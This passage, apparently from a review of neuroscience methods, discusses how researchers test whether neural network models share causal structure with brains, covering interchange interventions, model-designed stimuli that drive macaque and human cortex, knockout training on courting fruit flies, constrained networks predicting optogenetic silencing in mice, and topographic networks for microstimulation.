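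Grant tested the method mainly on counting. In the basic task, a network reads 1 to 20 items and then a signal, and must produce as many responses as there were items. In one variant, the correct number of responses is the count's remainder after division by 4, and in another it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. The networks were mostly small recurrent ones, which read one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The score is interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps in the worst-performing direction of transfer.

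Swaps between two recurrent networks that had learned the basic task from different random starting points worked well with as few as four of 128 coordinates. Stitching was nearly perfect with only two dimensions, which suggests that it is an easy test to pass. Networks trained on the basic, remainder and rounding tasks each fitted a high-level model with a single number variable, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swaps within one network. Two networks can therefore both have a variable for number and encode it differently. Grant tried only rotations and rescaling, and a more flexible map might align these codes.

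The comparison with a transformer, a network that can look back over the whole sequence at every step, is more relevant to brains. Transformers recompute the count at each step, whereas recurrent networks keep a running total. Changing the hidden state therefore affects the two differently, and swaps between them scored poorly. RSA did not detect this difference.

The extra term that Grant proposes for systems such as brains, where only half of these swaps are usually possible, is called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap into the brain should change a count of 3 to 7. The search looks through existing recordings for a moment when the count really was 7 and anything else that matters was as the swap should leave it. It then adds a penalty for the distance between that recorded state and the state that the swap would create:

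½‖h_new − h_recorded‖²

A further term penalizes a difference in direction between the two states. Grant tested this by treating one counting network like a brain, reading its activity but not manipulating it during the search. Afterwards, Grant manipulated the network to check the result. Swaps into this network worked better with the penalty than with either form of stitching that Grant tried, and swaps out of it did not get worse.

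All the systems in Grant's experiments are artificial, so the method's value for brain data has been proposed but not shown. The penalty guides the search toward the activity seen when the count is 7, but it can't establish that forcing the brain into that state would make an animal respond seven times. Grant suggests recording from an animal first, then running the search, and saving stimulation for a final check, which would at least reduce the stimulation needed.

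### Images that push neurons to chosen levels

The other half of the test uses a network to choose what to show an animal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 with V4 in macaques. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data, they recorded from three monkeys and built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet. They then generated images that the model predicted would strongly excite a site. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, write that the aim was either to drive a site beyond its usual maximum or to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The resulting images, which were odd synthetic patterns, changed the neurons' activity in the desired way.

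Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, aimed at IT and altered ordinary photographs so slightly that the changes are almost invisible. On the first day of each experiment they recorded about ten sites in a monkey's IT while it saw more than 10,000 images. Overnight they fitted a version of the ResNet-50 network to those sites. If f(x) is the predicted activity for photograph x, a change δ to its pixels should shift the activity by

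Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

The experimenter picked a direction u, such as "site 3 up, all others unchanged". A computer then adjusted each photograph's pixels over thousands of small steps to maximize the shift along u while keeping the shift in other directions under a set limit. On the second day, the monkey saw both the original and the altered photographs.

One site averaged 514 spikes per second for the altered versions, compared with between 54 and 294 for the originals. In a broader test on three animals, with targets that combined several sites, the average shift along the chosen direction was 2.7 times the standard deviation of normal responses and about 2.6 times as large as the unwanted shift. Gaziv and colleagues also used eleven target patterns across six sites to spell out "MIT", and the letters were recognizable in the recordings.

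The model regularly predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed, although it predicted fairly well which directions would be easier. It isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to the network. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the procedure on a simulated monkey whose "neurons" were units of the same network, so the model was correct by construction. The ratio of wanted to unwanted effects was still five times lower than predicted, because the fitted map was imperfect.

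*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* tested a more specific prediction. Its models generated images that differed from a neuron's single best image but should still excite the neuron strongly. When mice viewed both these images and randomly altered ones, the randomly altered images evoked only 55 percent as much activity on average, even though they were closer to the best image pixel by pixel. Overall resemblance to the best image therefore cannot explain the result, and the models had captured which changes a neuron tolerates.

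### Sentences that drive or suppress language areas

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, ran a similar test with people and sentences. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. Tuckute and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from one layer of GPT2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, to the average response of the language areas in the left hemisphere. They then used the regression to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

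Three new people then read both groups of sentences, mixed with the original ones. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the low group "We were sitting on the couch." Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7 percent higher for the high group and 97.5 percent lower for the low group. In four more people, who read the sentences grouped by type, it was 12.9 percent higher and 56.6 percent lower, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

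Predicted and measured responses to individual sentences correlated at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would reach 0.62, given how much people differ. Unexpected sentences evoked stronger responses, as did sentences that were somewhat odd but still recognizably language. GPT2-XL predicted the responses much better than models based only on how unexpected a sentence was. The experiment is a demanding test of prediction because it used new people and sentences unlike those used for fitting, but it doesn't show that GPT2-XL processes a sentence by the same steps as a person.

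### What a designed stimulus leaves in place

Grujičić and Illari report that Bashivan and colleagues likened their control of neurons to optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. The comparison is fair insofar as the experimenter chooses the image, so a change in the neurons' activity is an effect of the image. However, the neurons still respond to their usual inputs, and the image also changes activity in the retina, in every visual area between the retina and the recorded neurons, and in pathways that bypass those neurons. If the animal then behaves differently, any of these changes could be responsible.

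The two circuits for the same-or-different task show that this is a problem even with perfect control. An experimenter who can change only the inputs has to change a₃ or a₄ to change s₃₄, and in the rival circuit this also changes s₁₃ or s₂₄. Since the circuits give the same output for every input, no designed stimulus can distinguish them, however precisely it sets s₃₄. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change s₃₄ while keeping a₃ and a₄ fixed.

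Gaziv and colleagues got closer to this by trying to hold other neurons steady. If a photograph changed one group of neurons and nothing else in IT, a change in behavior would be fairly good evidence that the group matters, unless the signal bypassed IT. But they controlled only about ten sites in an area with some 10 million neurons, and they did not measure behavior. The problem is greater for Tuckute and colleagues, because a strange sentence may also hold the reader's attention and take more effort to understand.

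Grujičić and Illari similarly criticize the 2019 work for tracing a path back from neurons to images but not forward from neurons to behavior. They add that activity far above a neuron's normal range may be weak evidence of its normal role. They also see a conflict between Bashivan and colleagues, who controlled V4 through a matching intermediate stage of the network, and Sexton and Love, who found that V4 works best with late layers. The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because most of V4's activity could follow simple features, which matters for controlling it with images, while a small part carries the category information that a late layer can use.

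Electrical stimulation can change neurons' activity while the image stays the same. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) combines this technique with a network fitted to the stimulated area.

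## Silencing neuron types in courting flies and the matching units in a network

Experimenters can switch off one type of neuron in a living fruit fly and leave the rest of its brain working. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) silenced types of visual neuron in courting males. They also silenced the matching units in a network while training it to predict what those males did.

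### The bottleneck between the eye and the central brain

A courting male fly chases a female and sings to her by vibrating his wings. The song is either a steady hum (sine song) or a train of fast or slow pulses. He follows her mainly by sight, and what he sees reaches his central brain through about 200 types of neuron. The main group, called LC neurons here, has 57 known types and makes up about 3.5 percent of the neurons in the brain. Each type sends its output to its own small region.

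This anatomy suggests that each type is a separate channel that detects one feature and drives one behavior. Some evidence supports this. For example, LPLC2 neurons respond to approaching objects and trigger an escape jump, and LC10a neurons help a male track a female.

To find out whether courtship works this way, Cowley and colleagues bred males in which one type of LC neuron made tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from passing on signals. They did this for 23 types, counting two pairs of types that were silenced together as one type each. They then filmed and recorded 459 pairs of flies for up to half an hour each. The males included 75 controls and 13 to 24 for each silenced type.

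Males without working LC10a neurons often failed to start chasing, and on average they stayed 1.03 mm farther from the female than controls did. Males without working LC6 neurons stayed 2.15 mm closer. Blind males stayed 4.80 mm farther away than sighted ones, and Cowley and colleagues found that silencing any single type they tested had a smaller effect. They concluded that many types contribute to the behavior. But they tested fewer than half of the 57 types, so one they did not silence could also have a large role.

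### Knockout training

The network has three parts. The first takes in ten video frames, which the researchers reconstructed from the positions of the two flies to show about 300 milliseconds of what the male would have seen. The second is a layer of 23 units, one for each silenced neuron type, and all visual information has to pass through it. The third turns the activity of those units into six predictions: the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the probability of each kind of song.

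The units are interchangeable before training, so Cowley and colleagues simply assigned them to neuron types in numerical order. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a moment from the recordings and look up which neuron type, if any, was silent in that male.
2. Run the network on the ten frames before that moment, with the unit for the silent type set to zero.
3. Compare the prediction with what the male did, and adjust the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error.

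In symbols, if u(x) is the list of 23 activities that the frames x evoke and F is the last part of the network, then

prediction = F(m · u(x))

where m is a list of 23 multipliers. They are all 1 for a control male, and the kth is 0 for a male without type k.

Cowley and colleagues use an example to explain why this ties each unit to its neuron type. Suppose that only LPLC1 neurons carry the female's apparent size, and that males use her size to set their forward speed. Males without LPLC1 would then ignore her size. If another unit also carried her size, the network would wrongly predict that these males still respond to it. Training would reduce that error, so information about size ends up in the LPLC1 unit.

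The argument is exact in a simplified case where the output is a weighted sum of the units:

y(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + w₂₃u₂₃(x)

Silencing unit k lowers the output by wₖuₖ(x). Comparing silenced and intact flies over many stimuli would therefore show how type k responds to each stimulus, up to the constant factor wₖ, without any neural recordings. If wₖ is zero, the comparison shows nothing about these responses. Otherwise, their scale and sign remain unknown, because doubling uₖ and halving wₖ, or reversing the sign of both, changes no prediction. This is much less freedom than in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, because each unit that affects the output can only be rescaled individually.

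Cowley and colleagues tested knockout training on an artificial "brain", a linear network with eight hidden units. It recovered the activity of six of the units, and the other two barely affected the output. In a version with 16 units, of which only eight were silenced, it recovered most of those eight and none of the others.

### Predicting behavior

Cowley and colleagues tested the network on three-second stretches left out of training. For control males, it explained 50 percent of the frame-to-frame variance in forward speed and 17 percent in sideways speed. A perfect score is impossible, since a male does not always react to the same sight in the same way. The test stretches came from the same recordings as the training data, so the network had already been trained on the same flies and silenced types.

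The researchers also averaged the males' behavior for each silenced neuron type and compared these averages with the network's predictions. Across the 23 types, the correlation was 0.95 for forward speed and 0.87 for the probability of sine song.

These correlations overstate how much the network had learned about silencing. Cowley and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which silences a random unit instead of the matching one. These networks had no information about which neurons were silenced in which males, yet their correlations for movement were only slightly lower. This is possible because silenced males see different things. A male that does not chase sees a small, distant female, and a network that has learned how ordinary males behave will predict little song from him. Unconstrained networks, trained without silencing any units, did substantially worse. Over ten training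 runs, knockout training still gave the best predictions for all six kinds of behavior. Cowley and colleagues propose a future experiment that would show silenced and control males identical scenes in virtual reality, which would separate the direct effect of silencing from the effect of what the males see.

### Predicting the neurons' activity

The network's training data contained no neural recordings, so recordings are a more independent test. Cowley and colleagues used calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when active, to record five LC types in males that watched moving spots and a simulated female. All five were among the 23 silenced types, so the network had been trained on the behavioral effects of silencing them. For each type, they compared the recording with the activity of the one unit they had assigned to that type before training.

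With the simulated female, the unit explained about 35 percent of the variance on average, after correction for noise in the recordings. This was significantly more than in networks trained with dropout or without constraint, and an untrained network did worse still. The score ignores the scale and sign of the responses, which knockout training cannot determine. It also comes from the best of ten training runs, which Cowley and colleagues chose partly for its match to the neurons, so the 35 percent is probably somewhat high. However, knockout training also performed best when they pooled all ten runs.

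When they fitted a weighted combination of all 23 units to the recordings of each type, the score rose to about 65 percent, but the dropout and unconstrained networks did about as well as the knockout network. All three contained similar information about the neurons, but knockout training was better at putting it in the right units. An encoding model would not have revealed this difference, even though the difference determines which unit to switch off to imitate a silenced neuron type.

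The ten knockout networks were also more consistent with each other than networks trained in the other ways, both in the effects of silencing and in the activity of most units. Their consistency depended on the stimulus. The LC17 units responded similarly across runs when the simulated female changed position, but not when she changed size or turned around, and the LC18 units showed the opposite pattern. This would be expected if silencing a type affects behavior only in some situations, because knockout training would have no training signal in the others. It may also explain why the network predicted LC12 badly.

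### Predictions about combinations

Cowley and colleagues then switched off units in combinations that nobody had tried in flies. In one test, where the simulated female changed only in size, switching off ten of the units left the predicted forward speed unchanged, but switching off the other 13 changed it greatly. Most units responded to several features of the female and contributed to several behaviors, and removing any single unit usually made little difference. The network therefore predicts that courtship depends on combinations of LC types, including some known mainly for their role in escape.

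The wiring of the fly brain fits this prediction. In a map of a female's brain, 60 percent of the cell types that send signals to the LC neurons connect to at least two LC types, as do 56 percent of the types that receive signals from them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) counts this as further support. Shared wiring makes combinations of LC types possible, but it does not show that a male needs them to court. Cowley and colleagues also wanted to check the wiring in a male, which can now be done with the connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*.

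Silencing several neuron types together in real flies would be a better test. Every silencing that the network was scored on was also part of its training, and leaving one type out would not help, because a unit that is never silenced does not come to match any neuron. Combinations avoid this problem because each type can still be silenced alone during training, and the effects of single silencings do not determine the effects of combinations. Suppose three units all carry the female's size. In one network, the male's speed equals the larger of the first two activities, and in another it equals the largest of all three. Switching off any one unit changes nothing in either network, but switching off the first two reduces the speed to zero in the first network and has no effect in the second. So many single silencings had small effects that they may well leave the effects of combinations undetermined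 in real flies too.

Anyone who runs this test will first have to recalculate the predictions. To switch off combinations of units, Cowley and colleagues held each unit at its average activity, because zero can be far outside a unit's normal range. Tetanus toxin blocks all of the neurons' output, so the matching network units should be set to zero, as they were in training.

### Later silencing experiments

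No experiment published since then appears to have tested the combined effects, although several have silenced the same neurons one type at a time. The closest in subject is *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements of male courtship* (McKinney, Monroy Hernandez and Ben-Shahar, 2026). The researchers glued a female in place without her legs and wings so that males had only the shape and markings of her body to go by. Males kept about 1.5 times as far from her head as from the tip of her abdomen. They usually tapped her from behind, and they vibrated their wings near her head.

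McKinney and colleagues silenced LC4, LC9, LC10, LC16 and LC17 separately, with 32 silenced males and 32 controls for each. Silencing each type disturbed some part of the usual pattern. Tapping stayed mostly normal, but males no longer reliably chose the head end when they faced the female or vibrated their wings. The LC17 result is harder to interpret because the controls also tapped in unusual places. These results support the idea that several types contribute to courtship, but they do not test the network's predictions about combinations. The two studies may also conflict somewhat, because the direction the female faced had only a weak effect on most of the network's units. Running the network on a motionless female seen from different sides would show whether it predicts the changes in position.

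*Mating proximity blinds threat perception* (2024), by Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues, found that males without working LC16 neurons courted normally when undisturbed but kept courting when a predator-like shadow passed over them, while other males stopped. Activating LC16 with light made males stop courting even without a shadow. The network could not have learned this role for LC16 because its training data contained no such threats, so what it shows about a neuron type's role may apply only to undisturbed courtship.

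The effect of an LC type can also depend on the fly's internal state, as Schretter, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social state alters vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*. They made females aggressive by activating certain neurons, and used light to silence LC9, LC10a, LC11, or LC10b and LC10c together. Only silencing LC10a caused a lasting drop in aggression. They also traced a circuit that lets LC10a's signals through and blocks LC10c's when a female is aggressive. Two neurons that control which signals pass changed their activity in the same way when males began courting. The network of Cowley and colleagues takes only images as input and has no variable for such a state. Training it only on periods of likely courtship reduces this problem but does not remove it.

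### What the fly and the network share

Silencing a neuron type and silencing its paired unit are matched interventions, as defined at the start. The alignment map pairs each neuron type's total activity with one unit, and blocking that type's output corresponds to setting the unit to zero. For each of the 23 types, the network with that unit set to zero roughly predicts how the average male behaves with that type silenced.

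The only model that predicts both results is the network itself, with its 23 intermediate variables and the large learned functions before and after them. Nobody proposed a simpler high-level model. The evidence supports a shared causal diagram in which images affect 23 channels, the channels affect movement and song, and removing one channel has similar average effects in both systems. It doesn't show what each channel computes or how the rest of the brain combines the channels.

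A more informative high-level model might have variables for the female's size, position and direction, with rules for how each affects the male's speed and song. Single units in the network track these features poorly, but a weighted combination of all 23 units tracks them well. The rotated swaps of Geiger and colleagues would therefore be a natural way to look for these variables. The same swap in a fly would require setting many types of neuron to chosen levels of activity at once, but tetanus toxin can only silence them.

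## Switching off areas of mouse cortex and of networks fitted to it

The fly network was trained on the effects of every silencing it was scored on. A perturbation test is stricter, because it checks whether a model predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on networks fitted only to recordings of undisturbed activity in mouse cortex. They then switched off one area at a time in the networks and compared the results with what mice had done when experimenters switched off the same area.

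### Two circuits that differ only when disturbed

Suppose that two brain areas, A and B, are either both active on a trial or both silent. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input switches on A with probability p₀, and A always switches on B. In a feedback circuit, A and B have separate outside inputs, each of which arrives with probability p₁, and either area switches on the other. The probability that both areas are active in the feedback circuit is

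1 − (1 − p₁)² = 2p₁ − p₁²

This equals p₀ when p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀). If p₀ is 0.5, for example, p₁ is about 0.29. Both circuits are then active on half of all trials and silent on the other half, so recordings of the two areas cannot distinguish the circuits, however many are made. Silencing B does distinguish them. A is still active on 50 percent of trials in the feedforward circuit, but on only about 29 percent in the feedback circuit, because B can no longer switch it on.

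Sourmpis and colleagues built a more realistic version with two circuits of 500 simulated neurons each, half in area A and half in area B. Only the feedback circuit had connections from B to A; the other circuit was purely feedforward. They tuned the circuits so that the average activity of the two never differed by more than 0.51 spikes per second. Both circuits responded to a stimulus on about half of the trials, and these trials counted as hits.

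Experimenters usually silence a patch of mouse cortex by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons, which suppress nearby neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues imitated this by injecting current into the inhibitory neurons of B for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus. In other trials, they activated B by injecting current into its excitatory neurons. Silencing B left the hit rate unchanged in the feedforward circuit and lowered it by only 3 percentage points in the feedback circuit. Activating B revealed the wiring more clearly, because A's activity rose early only if B connected to it.

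### A generic network and a constrained one

The next step was to treat the two circuits as unknown brains and fit networks to 1,000 undisturbed trials from each. Every fitted network had one unit per recorded neuron, and nothing in the procedure indicated whether B was connected to A. Training adjusted the connections until each unit's average activity matched that of its neuron. It also had to match how activity varied from trial to trial, for which the measure was

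L = min over π of Σₖ ‖aₖ − d_π(k)‖²

Here aₖ is the activity of each area over time in simulated trial k, and π pairs each simulated trial with a recorded one. The pairing is necessary because hits happen partly by chance, so the seventh simulated trial need not resemble the seventh recorded one. A lower L means a better fit.

Sourmpis and colleagues fitted two kinds of recurrent network. The generic kind is the one most researchers use for such data. Its units have smoothly varying activity, and any unit can excite or inhibit any other. The constrained kind has four features taken from biology:

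- Its units fire discrete spikes.
- Each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory units connect only to units in their own area.
- Training favors sparse connections between areas.

The generic networks fitted new undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained networks did. But when B was silenced or activated, their predictions of the change in hit rate were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks. When Sourmpis and colleagues silenced B in the generic networks, every trial became a hit.

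The real effect of silencing B was so small that a model predicting no change would also have done well on that half of the test. The result is therefore better evidence that generic networks can produce large false effects than that constrained networks capture small real ones. The networks' activity in A is more informative, and during perturbations its distance from the true activity was 1.19 for the generic networks and 0.26 for the constrained ones.

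### Why the sign and reach of inhibition matter

Sourmpis and colleagues removed the features one at a time to find out which ones helped. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the feedforward circuit and the second is for the feedback circuit. All the numbers are distances from the true activity, so lower is better.

| Network | Undisturbed trials | Perturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
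| Without Dale's law | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.54 / 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.46 |
| Without sparse connections between areas | 0.20 / 0.19 | 1.37 / 0.19 |
| Generic | 0.16 / 0.17 | 1.15 / 1.22 |

These networks barely differed on undisturbed trials. On perturbed trials, Dale's law and local inhibition made the most consistent difference, and spikes made no significant difference. The preference for sparse connections seemed to help only with the feedforward circuit, which had no connections from B to A, and that result varied greatly between fitted networks.

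An example shows how the two important constraints work. Suppose a neuron in A receives input from an excitatory neuron e and an inhibitory neuron i in B, and that e and i are equally active on every undisturbed trial. The true connection strengths are 2 from e and 0 from i, because i connects only within B. When e and i both have activity 1, the total input to the neuron in A is 2. Strengths of 3 and −1, or of 1 and 1, would give the same total, so we cannot tell from the recordings which strengths are right.

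Now light raises i to 2, and i silences e. The true input to A falls from 2 to 0. With strengths of 3 from e and −1 from i, the modelled input falls to −2, so the model wrongly predicts that the light inhibits A directly. With strengths of 1 and 1, the input stays at 2, so the model predicts no effect. Dale's law excludes strengths of 1 and 1 because i cannot excite anything. Restricting inhibition to local connections also excludes 3 and −1, which leaves only the true strengths.

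Sourmpis and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. The light acts on a particular type of neuron, and the constraints ensure that the first effect of those neurons on their targets has the right sign and stays in the right area. Undisturbed recordings contain too little information for a network to learn this in training.

### Predicting when a mouse will lick

For the real test, Sourmpis and colleagues used data from *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions* (Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues, 2021). Thirsty mice had learned to detect a brief deflection of one whisker, which occurred on half the trials. A sound one second later signalled that they could lick a spout for water. A mouse that licked on a trial without a deflection had to wait longer for the next trial. The experimenters recorded 6,182 units (signals that each probably came from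 a single neuron) in 12 areas of 18 mice. In other sessions, they silenced one area at a time around the whisker deflection, during the delay or after the sound.

The fitted networks had 1,500 neurons, 250 from each of six areas. Two of the areas process whisker touch, two are involved in whisker movement, one helps plan licking, and one controls the tongue and jaw. Each network combined data from many sessions because no session recorded all of these neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues classified neurons as excitatory or inhibitory from the shape of their spikes. They also fitted a weighted sum of the excitatory activity to the mouse's jaw movements, and a separate classifier detected licks from the simulated movements.

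The generic networks again fitted undisturbed activity better than the constrained networks, with a loss of 0.62 against 0.76, but they predicted the effects of silencing less accurately. Their predicted change in lick rate was off by an average of 21 percentage points across areas and time windows, against 16 for the constrained networks. So a network can fit activity better and still be worse at predicting the effects of an intervention.

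A model can fit well and also predict interventions well. Without spikes, the constrained network's loss was 0.64, almost as low as the generic network's, and it predicted lick rates only slightly worse than with spikes. Spikes therefore accounted for most of the constrained network's poorer fit, while Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of its improvement in prediction. Choosing among these networks by fit alone would still have meant picking the generic one.

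The five-point gap is modest and, although statistically significant (p = 0.014), comes from only three to six fitted networks of each kind. Sourmpis and colleagues also chose the strength of the simulated light so that their model, apparently the constrained one, best matched the recorded lick rates. The test was therefore not entirely independent of the silencing data, and this choice may have favored the constrained networks. The error of a model that predicts no change in licking would be a useful baseline.

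The constrained networks accurately predicted the effects of silencing the primary touch area, the lick-planning area and the tongue and jaw area. They underestimated the effects of silencing the secondary touch area and both whisker movement areas. Sourmpis and colleagues conclude that the model is consistent with a causal chain from touch to planning to movement. But the networks underestimated the effect of silencing the secondary whisker movement area, which Esmaeili and colleagues had singled out as a likely link between touch and lick planning. The networks may therefore reproduce the start and end of the chain but not the middle.

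Recordings of the other areas during silencing would help to locate the error, but the experimenters measured only behavior in these sessions. Sourmpis and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to a reviewer that they could not compare the networks' activity during silencing with a mouse's. Two networks could predict the same lick rate but differ in how silencing one area affects the other five.

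### Part of the computation, or a way to simulate the light?

The constrained networks may do better because the biological detail is part of the computation. Cortex would then get from a touch to a lick through excitation that travels between areas and inhibition that stays within them, and a network without this division would reach similar activity by different steps. Alternatively, the detail may be needed only to simulate the light's effect. The light excites inhibitory neurons, and a network can imitate this only if the matching units inhibit their neighbors.

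The second reading raises the question of whether the interventions were matched. Suppose a high-level model has one variable for the activity of each area. Injecting current into the inhibitory neurons of area B then counts as setting B's variable to zero if the current silences B. In a generic network, the corresponding units may excite their neighbors, so the same current may not silence B. The experimenters would then have carried out a different intervention on the network, so its wrong prediction wouldn't show that it computes differently.

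In the example with e and i, if an experimenter sets both neurons to zero directly, the input to A is 0 under all three sets of connection strengths, so even the wrong models make the right prediction. To test the two readings, an experimenter could set every unit in an area of the generic network to zero, without going through the inhibitory units, and see whether it then predicts licking as well as the constrained network. Sourmpis and colleagues used injected current in both kinds of network, so their results don't show which reading is right. However, their own explanation, that constraints help when they describe how the perturbation acts on the circuit, is closer to the second reading.

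Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025), in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*, came close to the direct version. Their network has a module for each brain region and no cell types. They fitted it to undisturbed recordings from mice that licked left or right depending on a tone. To imitate the silencing of the lick-planning area, they zeroed all messages from that area's module to the others. The network correctly predicted that, of four regions, the part of the thalamus most connected to this area would be affected most and a region of the midbrain least. Here the experimenters had recorded neural activity during the silencing, so Liu and colleagues could compare the effects region by region.

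This shows that a network without cell types can predict some effects of silencing when the experimenter silences the area directly. But the test is fairly easy, because random guessing would correctly identify both the most and the least affected of four regions one time in twelve, and the best-connected region was, unsurprisingly, affected most.

Liu and colleagues needed a different kind of constraint. In one of their simulations, an upstream area passed on a stimulus and a downstream area added it up over time to reach a decision. Some overly flexible models reproduced all the activity but did the addition in the upstream area. Requiring each module to compute its messages from its predicted firing rates, which the recordings constrain, moved the addition to the downstream area. This constraint doesn't involve light or cell types, so accurate causal predictions may also require a model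 to assign each computation to the correct area.

Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) provide some support for the first reading in *Disentangling the Roles of Distinct Cell Classes with Cell-Type Dynamical Systems*. They fitted simpler, linear models to the activity of 109 neurons in one rat that had to judge whether it heard more clicks on the left or the right. Models with separate excitatory and inhibitory variables predicted undisturbed activity better than models without them. The need to simulate light cannot explain this, because there was no light in those trials. However, the constraints may just have reduced overfitting, since the dataset had only 353 trials.

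The constrained model also reproduced the pattern of earlier silencing experiments in other rats. Silencing a frontal area biased the rats' choices only when it was done in the second half of a trial, while silencing part of the striatum, a region below the cortex, biased them in either half. The unconstrained model did not reproduce this pattern, but it had no variables for cell types, so Jha and colleagues silenced a random half of its variables for each area, and the interventions were again unmatched. They also searched for a suitable silencing strength and compared only the pattern of the biases, not their size.

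Together, these results make the second reading a plausible explanation for much of the generic networks' failure, especially in the artificial circuits. They do not show whether a mouse's decision to lick depends on the division between excitation and inhibition or another kind of circuit could carry out the same steps.

Interventions on a few neurons chosen for their function would be a finer test. If Y is the total jaw movement and uᵢ is the input to neuron i, a small change in the inputs should change the movement by about

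ΔY ≈ Σᵢ (∂Y/∂uᵢ) Δuᵢ

A fitted network gives these derivatives directly, whereas measuring them in an animal would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons. Sourmpis and colleagues used them to pick 20 neurons at a time, and stimulating those neurons increased or reduced jaw movement as predicted. So far they have done this only in simulation, with a constrained network in place of the mouse.

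### Fitting networks to perturbations

A reviewer of the paper suggested that training on perturbed trials might remove the need for some of the biological constraints. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that it would probably improve predictions, but they had too few such trials, and including them would have defeated the purpose of the test. They added that even a model trained on perturbations must be tested on some it has never seen.

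More anatomical detail may not be enough on its own. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, passive recordings leave a model's parameters uncertain even when researchers know the complete wiring.

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, take up the reviewer's option, with electrical stimulation. Their model describes a brain recording with a few hidden variables x, which change from one moment to the next according to

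xₜ₊₁ = m · g(xₜ) + Buₜ + noise

Here uₜ is the stimulation, B determines which variables it reaches, and g describes how the variables normally affect each other. m is 0 for any variable the stimulation reaches, which cuts that variable off from its usual causes. Tolle and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. One condition is that, for every pair of variables, some intervention reaches exactly one of the two.

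In the simulations, models often reconstructed the recorded activity almost perfectly even when they had recovered the wrong dynamics. Their ability to predict the whole course of the activity from its starting state alone was a better guide to whether they had recovered the right ones. Recovery improved with more stimulations and when stimulation strength varied, and it was worst with pulses of one strength at regular intervals.

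Tolle and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex and from a person with epilepsy. For the person, they left one stimulation site out of training. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses at this site was 0.71 for a nonlinear model and 0.37 for a linear one. Neither model had cell types. The site was only 3.5 millimeters from one used in training, and the test had only ten trials, so the model may have mostly interpolated between neighboring sites. The proof also assumes that stimulation completely overrides a variable's usual causes, but a current pulse may only add to them.

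## Stimulating and suppressing object-recognition cortex in macaques and in topographic networks

The generic networks fitted to mouse cortex may have failed partly because they could not reproduce the light's effect on cortex. Microstimulation raises a similar problem. An experimenter passes small currents through an electrode, which excite the neurons near its tip. A network can reproduce this only if its units have positions on a simulated sheet of tissue. Units in most image-recognition networks have no such positions, so a unit that responds to faces is no nearer to one that responds to eyes than to one that responds to wheels.

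Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) form a rough map of what they respond to. Those that respond most strongly to faces tend to cluster in face patches, while other patches respond most strongly to bodies. Current from an electrode in the middle of a face patch therefore reaches mostly face neurons and should make an animal more likely to report a face. A network needs a similar map to predict this effect.

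### Giving a network a map

In a topographic network, each unit has a fixed place on a flat sheet that stands for the surface of the cortex. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, built theirs from ResNet-18, a standard image network. Training minimizes

L = L_task + 0.25 Σₖ SLₖ

L_task is an ordinary training objective, which rewards the network for responding alike to two altered copies of the same photograph. SLₖ is a spatial loss for layer k. To compute it, the researchers take many pairs of units from the same neighborhood of the sheet and check whether closer pairs respond more alike:

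SLₖ = 1 − corr(rᵢⱼ, Dᵢⱼ), with Dᵢⱼ = 1/(dᵢⱼ + 1)

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units i and j across images, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two units. D is 1 for two units in the same place, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.25 at a distance of 3. The units stay where they are, so training can lower this loss only by changing what they respond to. Clusters of units that prefer faces appear in the deepest layer, which stands for IT, although neither part of the objective mentions faces. (Some of the training sets did contain extra photographs of faces.)

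A perturbation module then translates the settings of the stimulator into changes in the units' activity. For a unit at distance d from the electrode, the change is

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ)

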